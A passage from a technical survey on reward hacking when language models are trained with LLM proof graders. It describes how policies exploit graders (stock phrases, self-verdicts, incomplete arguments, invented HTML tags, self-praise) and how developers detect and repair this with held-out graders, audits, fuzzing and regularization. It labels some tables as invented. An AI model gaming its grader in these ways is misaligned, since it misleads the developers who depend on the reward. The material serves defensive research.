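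The balanced test works only if the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. When Mahdavi and colleagues added a marking scheme to the prompt, the untrained judge's precision rose to 92%, presumably because it could compare each proof's answer with the one in the scheme.

### Training a judge on more varied proofs

A judge may learn shortcuts from a narrow set of proofs, so a natural remedy is to vary them. Yang and colleagues collected 20,904 labelled proofs of olympiad and Putnam problems, excluding geometry. They varied the source of the problems, which of four models (including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini) wrote the proof, and whether the model filled in hidden steps, rewrote a reference proof or wrote a new one from scratch.

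To label a generated proof, they collected five verdicts from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They then had human markers check a small sample from each of 30 combinations of source, method and model, and threw out 12 of the combinations. In the remaining 18, the labels matched the human verdicts 94.3% of the time. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for marking everything. However, the filter removes the proofs on which judges disagree, which are probably the most instructive. Like DeepSeek's labelling rule, it also leaves in wrong labels when the judges all make the same mistake.

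The varied data gave better all-round results than a narrower set. The table compares three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of which was trained on about 3,000 human-graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus.

| 8B judge (2025 base model) | Yang and colleagues' test set | Open Proof Corpus test set |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| Trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 64.6% | 82.0% |
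| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% |

Training on one collection raised accuracy by 11 points on that collection's test and lowered it by 7 points on the other collection's test. A developer who ran only the first test would have chosen a judge that was worse than the untrained model on unfamiliar proofs.

Each kind of variety contributed to accuracy on Yang and colleagues' test set. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9% without the varied methods, to 72.9% without the varied sources, and to 74.1% without the extra models. These reduced sets were also much smaller, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the set without the extra models had less data than the set without the varied sources and still did better.

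The training also seems to have made the judge better at telling flawed proofs from correct ones, not just stricter. The published figures imply that it rejected about 57% of flawed proofs, up from 44%, and still accepted about 90% of correct ones. But it also accepted more than 40% of flawed proofs, which is far too many if its verdicts are used as a reward.

Yang and colleagues' data are varied but quite unbalanced within each combination. The label is "correct" for 94% of the OlympiadBench proofs that GPT-5-mini rewrote, but for only 11% of DeepSeek-R1's completions of US olympiad proofs. By the published counts, a judge that recognized the combination and always guessed its more common label would be right on 80% of the training set, compared with 66% for always guessing "correct". The gain on the Open Proof Corpus suggests that ProofVerifier learned more than which label is more common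 in each combination. But its accuracy was only 58% to 69% on versions of the test set written in the style of a mathematics forum, a textbook or a research article. Either the judge still relies on style, or the restyling introduced flaws.

A judge trained with reinforcement learning can also exploit weaknesses in its own reward. Yang and colleagues rewarded their judge only for its final verdict, which a guess gets right about half the time. Early in training, acceptances tended to be shorter than rejections, which had to explain a flaw. GRPO's length normalization gives a short response as much total weight as a long one, and with it the judge's analyses shrank almost to nothing while its reward still looked good. Weighting every token equally, as in DAPO, made the analyses increasingly long and empty. Yang and colleagues mixed the two weightings and had another model withhold the reward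 from analyses that went in circles or ended in an abrupt, unsupported verdict.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Detection rates by type don't yet tell a developer which flaw to worry about. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure, described in the previous section, multiplies how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. They tested it on empty answers and self-awarded verdicts, but the calculation works for mathematical flaws as well. Yang and colleagues sorted 97 flawed proofs by type, which gives enough to try it:

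| Type of flaw | Share of flawed proofs | Accepted by ProofVerifier-8B | Accepted, per 1,000 flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 38% | 59 |
| Incomplete argument | 56.7% | 43% | 245 |
| Invented result | 27.8% | 44% | 123 |

The judge accepts invented results slightly more often than incomplete arguments, but incomplete arguments would be rewarded twice as often because they are twice as common. A developer should therefore fix the judge's handling of incomplete arguments first. A real forecast would have to use the share of each flaw type in the policy's own output. It should also use narrower types, because a judge's acceptance of a particular string could differ from the average for its category by as much as 67 points within one of Lyu and colleagues' categories.

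Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the policy began exploiting a pattern after receiving between 234 and 804 rewards for it, so doubling the exposure about halved the time this took. Measuring the policy's tendencies took 4,000 responses, about 5% of those it generates in one training run.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9%, compared with 93.3%) led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one did so in only one.

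Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern in each of four runs and predicted which of the others would come first. They were right in three runs and wrong in the fourth, where the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of all responses, so the pattern earned almost no advantage under GRPO. Subtracting the average acceptance rate from the pattern's rate before multiplying would have corrected for this. Exposure also doesn't cover patterns that nobody has listed, and all the evidence comes from one small policy on final-answer problems.

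Software testers find bugs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many altered inputs and looking for wrong behaviour. This method can add to the list. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to rule-based checkers for arithmetic answers, structured commands and small programs. He ran each input through a permissive checker with planted bugs and a stricter one, collected the cases that only the permissive checker accepted, and altered those cases further. On the arithmetic problems, such cases made up 51% of the inputs in the first round and 100% after one round of alterations.

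A search can find such errors with very little feedback. One that drew from a fixed pool of arithmetic responses found an error the checker accepted within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. Ray also added the missing checks one at a time. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false acceptances from 83% to 23%. Adding a test for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining false acceptances, and tightening the numerical tolerance then removed them all.

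Fuzzing a proof grader would work differently because no strict checker is always right. The developer could use a more expensive panel of judges instead and send the disagreements to experts. When the grader accepts a flawed proof, the developer could rename its variables, move the gap, or add a sentence justifying the gap for the next round. Trying variations of each successful proof is closer to what happens in training than testing a fixed set of flaws. Ray didn't train a language model, so nobody knows how many of the errors found this way a policy would also find.

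He found that a checker for structured commands got a perfect score, accepting none of 80 faulty inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. If the program around a proof grader counts unreadable output as a rejection, the test should report those cases separately.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the grader rejects all of 100 flawed proofs. If its true false-acceptance rate is f and the proofs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. For f = 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 3%. In general, the upper limit after n clean results is

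1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The last column of the table applies the limit to a batch of 1,024 proofs, of which 95% are flawed.

| Flawed proofs tested, none accepted | Highest rate still plausible | Flawed proofs accepted per batch at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 252 |
| 48 | 6.1% | 59 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

At 3%, a thousand batches would contain about 29,000 rewarded flawed proofs. The limits are also much weaker for a single type of flaw. If the 100 proofs cover ten types equally, each type has only ten proofs and a limit of 26%.

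Even these limits hold only for proofs like the tested ones. Suppose that one type makes up 0.5% of the policy's flawed proofs and the grader accepts it every time. A random sample of 100 flawed proofs has a 61% chance of including none of that type. During training, however, the policy writes about five such proofs in every batch and earns a reward for each. If Lyu and colleagues' range of 234 to 804 rewards applied here, the policy would begin to exploit the flaw after roughly 50 to 160 batches, or sooner, because training makes rewarded flaws more common.

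Two common practices make a clean result weaker evidence than the formula suggests. One is writing many flawed proofs for only a few problems. TROJAN's 48 hand-made solutions come from six problems, and a grader that handles one of those problems well may catch every flaw in its solutions. The other is repairing the grader after each failure, for example by changing its prompt, and repeating the same test until no flawed proof passes. The final result then shows only that the grader works on those proofs, so the developer needs new flawed proofs, on new problems, to measure the repaired grader.

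## Detecting exploitation during training and repairing the grader

A test of 100 flawed proofs can miss a flaw that the policy later writes several times in every batch, so the developer has to keep checking the grader during training. The log should include:

- the training reward
- the marks of a *held-out grader*, a separate and usually stronger grader that scores proofs during training but never supplies the reward
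- expert marks on a small sample of proofs
- proof length
- style, measured as the share of proofs with features such as stock openings, self-verdicts or phrases like "it is easy to see"
- sudden jumps in any of these.

Response length and jumps in the pass rate are easy to track, and both have exposed real failures. Responses shrank to a few words in the run that collapsed to stock phrases, and a sharp rise in the pass rate led LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers to the loophole in their Lean checker. A change in length or style is a reason to read some proofs, but it can be harmless. QED-Nano's responses, for example, got shorter because the policy stopped repeating itself.

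*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine for the held-out marks in which the current policy answers a fixed set of questions, unlike those in training, every 20 training steps. The training grader and a stronger model from another family both mark the answers. The log records the stronger model's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training grader credits but the stronger one rejects. On a run like QED-Nano's, checking 200 proofs every 20 steps would add about 1% to the number of proofs the policy writes.

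### Rising reward and stalled marks

The main sign of exploitation is a training reward that keeps rising while independent marks level off or fall. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Accepted by training grader | Accepted by held-out grader | Correct, according to experts | Implied false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 24% | 19% | 18% | 8% |
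| 200 | 33% | 25% | 24% | 13% |
| 300 | 52% | 26% | 20% | 41% |
| 400 | 71% | 24% | 12% | 68% |

The held-out marks stop rising after step 200, and by step 400 the policy is barely better than at the start, even though the scores in the training grader's column rise steadily.

The last column comes from the earlier formula for expected reward. If the training grader accepts a share a of all proofs and a share P is correct, then

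f = (a − tP) / (1 − P).

The table assumes that the grader accepts 95% of correct proofs (t). If the grader's error rates were constant, f would stay at 5%, and the gap between the percentage of proofs accepted and the percentage that are correct would narrow as the policy improved, because there would be fewer flawed proofs to accept. In the table, the gap widens from 4 points to 9 by step 200, while all the marks are still rising. The calculation can therefore give a warning before the curves separate.

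How early the warning comes depends on how many proofs the experts read. If they read 50 each time, the 24% at step 200 is 12 proofs, and the true share could be between 13% and 38%. That range is compatible with no change in f. At step 300, even the top of the range, 34%, implies that the grader accepts about 30% of flawed proofs.

The developer can't replace the independent marks with a cleverer analysis of the reward curve. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a situation in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so the policy receives the same updates and the training record is identical. An alarm computed from that record goes off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

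### Choosing the held-out grader

If GPT-OSS-20B supplies the reward and the held-out grader is another OpenAI model, the two may share a blind spot. Both sets of marks would then rise together when the policy learns to exploit it, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. A model from another family is less likely to have the same blind spots, though the studies of judge panels found many shared errors across families too. In the invented table, the held-out grader accepts 24% of proofs at step 400 when only 12% are correct, so at least half of its acceptances are false, which can be seen only from the expert column.

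The held-out grader also needs different information from the training grader. If both use the same marking scheme, the held-out grader can catch the training grader's misreadings of the scheme but will repeat any errors in the scheme itself. A developer can have it mark some proofs without the scheme, judging only whether the argument is complete and correct.

### Grader failures and rubric failures

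*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these two problems using medical and science questions. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO, and the reward was the weighted share of a question's criteria that a training grader marked as met. GPT-4o-mini was the weak training grader and GPT-OSS-120B was the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses by the same criteria, but its grades were never used as the reward.

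Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check. They define the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

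With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's marks improved much less and then levelled off. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In an audit before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The exploitation rate is much higher because it counts only new credits, which show what the policy is currently learning.

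Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, confirmed that the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini got worse. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training and reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training grader had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and grouped the descriptions. The causes are easy to imagine in proof grading, as the earlier problem about the sequence aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c illustrates:

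- In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. A proof might state the bound on d(m) but never combine it with the rule for the sequence.
- In 35%, the grader credited something the response hadn't said. A proof grader might supply the missing argument for terms below 2c + 2 itself.
- In 29%, the grader accepted something too vague or merely related. It might accept "the terms cannot keep growing" as a proof that the sequence is bounded.

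If proof graders make the same mistakes, splitting a checkpoint with several parts into separate items should help with the first kind.

The weak grader produced about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that grading by criteria in general causes the errors, rather than one model's blind spots. But both training graders are OpenAI models, so the comparison can't rule out a weakness common to OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and an error counted only if all three members rejected the credit. The count would therefore miss errors caused by any blind spot that GPT-5.4 shared with the training graders.

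To look for failures of the rubric itself, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric's criteria. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when given the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when not given them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

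A likely reason is that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell slightly. This is a correlation, and each configuration had only one training run.

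Proof marking schemes have a similar imbalance. In the scheme for the sequence problem, all 7 marks reward the presence of a step, and only the deductions and zero-credit items address errors. The loss of conciseness matters less for proofs, since a long proof can still be valid. "Is this proof correct?" also has a more definite answer than "Which medical answer is better?", so marks given without a scheme should be more informative for proofs than they were for medical answers.

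Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without the rubric. In their runs, this difference shrank as the panel's marks rose (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). It reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks, even when the training reward was still climbing. The measurement used 10 responses to each of 300 questions, and 3,000 proofs would be about three of QED-Nano's training batches. Nobody has reported trying the method on proofs, and by Moya and colleagues' argument it can't work in every case.

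### Dating the start of exploitation

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment where this can be measured. One judge marks the response normally. A second judge, with a planted bias, adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a particular feature, such as self-praise. Subtracting the normal mark from the total reward gives the amount due to the planted bias.

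Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which this difference and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both pass their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common onset step.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with four planted biases in each. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

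| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, a rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health, phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bias gave scores of 33.3 on the instruction benchmark and 47.4 on the health benchmark, and every exploiting policy scored lower.

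Exploitation began earlier when the exploited feature tended to occur in good responses, presumably because training reinforced it along with the good work. In proofs, confident prose and standard phrases are probably such features. Self-praise, which is close to a self-verdict, took more than 450 steps to appear in both tasks, so a developer who stopped checking after seeing no exploitation for 400 steps would have missed it.

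Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In every run except the one with the rigid format, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. Checking every 20 or 25 steps would catch the increase much sooner than checking every few hundred.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training log and compares early responses with late ones. It has access to the questions, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate reward for the planted feature. Its best version dated the onset of exploitation to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the run with the rigid format. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step's responses in isolation, missed the exploitation in all three health runs.

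This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' result, because the agent brings its own knowledge of what a good response looks like and can recognize self-praise as irrelevant to a health question. A false lemma is harder to recognize, because the agent would need to know that it is false, which the training grader failed to notice. The dates would also be less certain for proofs, because there is no planted bonus to subtract. The method of comparing old and new proofs side by side should carry over. For example, an agent could notice that "by a standard argument" now appears where the policy used to write out a calculation, then send those proofs to an expert.

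### The human check of QED-Nano

Qu and colleagues looked for exploitation in natural-language proofs. An evaluator on their team, experienced in judging proofs written by language models, read a sample of QED-Nano's solutions and compared their own judgments with Gemini 3 Pro's marks. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems, found it occasionally a little generous, and saw no clear evidence of exploitation.

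The one large disagreement was over problem 2 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which QED-Nano, with extended search, had attempted by heavy computation. The evaluator judged the solution incorrect because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't consider the computational approach deliberate reward hacking, since other models often tried similar ones.

But exploitation doesn't have to be deliberate, since training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. The evaluator also noted that QED-Nano has a strong tendency to use computation in geometry. That may be a legitimate way for a small model to solve such problems, or a habit that the grader rewarded too readily. Comparing proofs from the start and end of training would help distinguish these explanations.

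The check also tested the wrong grader for this purpose. GPT-OSS-20B supplied the reward during training, but Gemini 3 Pro marked the finished model. Exploits learned against GPT-OSS-20B might not raise Gemini's marks, so agreement between Gemini and the evaluator can't show that GPT-OSS-20B resisted exploitation. An expert could test this directly by reading proofs that GPT-OSS-20B accepted late in training. Gemini was not fully independent either, because it had written the marking schemes for training and supplied the reference marks for choosing between candidate graders.

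Qu and colleagues report that benchmark scores rose along with the training reward, and the improvement on problems with final answers didn't depend on any proof grader. This indirect evidence makes a collapse unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest amount of exploitation.

### Stopping, rolling back and changing the grader

When the warning signs appear, the developer should stop the run and have experts read proofs that the two graders disagree about. If many of the training grader's acceptances are wrong, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before the exploit began to spread. In the invented table, this means step 200 or earlier, even if the developer notices only at step 400. With batches of 1,024 proofs, going back from step 400 to step 200 discards about 205,000 proofs and their grading. Saving checkpoints more frequently can reduce this loss.

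A rollback alone only delays the exploitation, because the policy is likely to find the same weakness again unless the developer repairs the grader first. Ending training and keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out marks takes less work. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader run, this would have kept the policy from step 200 but given up the further progress that a better grader made possible.

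The exploit should then go into the test set, in several wordings and on several problems. This takes little work beyond having the experts confirm the flaws.

The repair depends on what failed. If the rubric rewarded the wrong thing, a better grader will only apply it more accurately. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. It contrasts this with *Rubric Dropout*, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy never faces the same rubric twice. Leaving out criteria could cause problems for proofs, where a later checkpoint often makes sense only if the proof has earned an earlier one.

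If the grader misread a sound grading scheme, the developer can retrain it on the flawed proofs it accepted. The training data also needs correct proofs in the same style. Otherwise the grader may learn to reject every proof containing "a standard argument shows", even when the argument is standard.

Replacing the grader is quicker but usually makes every later proof more expensive to grade. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason developers keep using weak graders. The new grader's marks also aren't comparable with the old ones, so the developer should have both graders mark the same saved proofs before resuming training. If the held-out grader is used for the reward, the run needs a new held-out grader.

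### Where to spend expert audits

Experts can't read every proof, but they can concentrate on those the training grader accepted, since only these can be false acceptances. The most useful to read are those that the held-out grader rejects, those on problems the policy rarely solves, and those in a style that has recently become common.

Some audits should still go to proofs that look fine. Suppose the training grader accepts 1,000 proofs and the held-out grader rejects 100 of them. Experts read 50 of those 100 and find 40 flawed. They also read 45 of the other 900 and find 3 flawed. Each audited proof stands for 2 proofs in the first group and 20 in the second, so the estimated number of flawed proofs is

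40 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 140.

Experts who read only the disputed proofs would have put the number at 80. The estimate for the undisputed group is rough, however, because three flawed proofs in a sample of 45 are compatible with anywhere from about 13 to 165 in the full 900.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training itself. Their method, *projected audit correction*, pushes the policy away from accepted responses that an audit has shown to be wrong. It first removes the part of this push that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate is growing. If the grader accepts every correct response, then

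acceptance rate = share correct + share wrongly accepted.

The correction leaves the growth of the left side alone, so any reduction in wrongly accepted responses becomes an equal gain in correct ones.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, using a simple task in which the model replaced digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that began wrong but had the right last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, exploiting and rejected responses.

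| Training | Correct responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |
| With audits of a random quarter | 95.2% |

GRPO alone had an acceptance rate of 99.4%, so its reward looked almost perfect. Using a quarter of the audits worked nearly as well as using all of them, probably in part because there was only one exploit to find. But proofs can be wrong in many ways, and a small sample may contain few examples of each.

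Auditing even a quarter of the accepted proofs would take a lot of expert time. If the grader accepts 12% of a batch of 1,024, experts would have to read about 30 proofs per batch, or 30,000 over a thousand batches. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours. Reading fewer makes the correction noisy, because each flawed proof the experts find has to represent many unread ones. Moya and colleagues' audits were also always right, whereas experts sometimes miss flaws, and real graders reject some correct proofs. For now, using audits to measure false acceptances and retrain the grader seems more practical than using them to correct every update.

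### Restraining the policy

The developer can also limit how the policy changes, without touching the grader. The usual method is a *KL penalty*, which subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting policy. When the policy chooses between two styles, the best it can do under the penalty is to multiply the original odds of the better-paid style by

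exp(difference in reward / β).

In the earlier invented example, a confident style earned an average reward of 0.61 and a plain one 0.14, and 1% of proofs were confident at the start. If each style is treated as a single choice, the final share of confident proofs is about 9% with β = 0.2, 52% with β = 0.1 and 99% with β = 0.05. A strong enough penalty therefore contains the exploit. But with β = 0.2, a valid new method that started at 1% and raised the reward by the same amount would also end at about 9%, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is an improvement.

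*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the KL penalty with *gradient regularization*, which penalizes the squared length of the reward's gradient. The gradient is large where a small change in the policy changes the reward a lot. The idea is that many exploits are narrow peaks in the reward, such as an odd piece of formatting that happens to confuse the judge, while real improvements should still earn a high reward after small changes to the policy.

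They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with final answers. In one version, an exact rule set the reward. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received the true answer and judged each response on a scale from 1 to 5. Without any restraint, the policy learned to fill its responses with brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell. The table gives the final accuracy on test problems.

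| Reward and policy size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the judge supplied the reward and training used neither a KL penalty nor gradient regularization, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Both methods prevented this, and gradient regularization did better. Neither made the judge as good a source of reward as the exact rule. The KL penalty also slowed genuine improvement, lowering the smaller policy's score by 8 points when the reward was exact. Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano without a KL penalty.

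Gradient regularization needs a second gradient calculation at each step, and the developer has to tune its strength. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs on harder problems, the extra calculation raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. The gradient norm is worth logging even without regularization, because it rose when the policy began to exploit the judge.

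Much of this may not apply to serious but flawed proofs. Brackets and tags probably fool a grader only in particular arrangements, but a grader that tends to accept "the other case is similar" may accept it in many wordings and on many problems, so the reward there would be flat as well as wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such regions, which would make the gradient a misleading warning sign, although they didn't see this happen. Moya and colleagues did find that the method failed in a small simulated task, where wrongly accepted responses became more common under gradient regularization but rarer with their audit correction.
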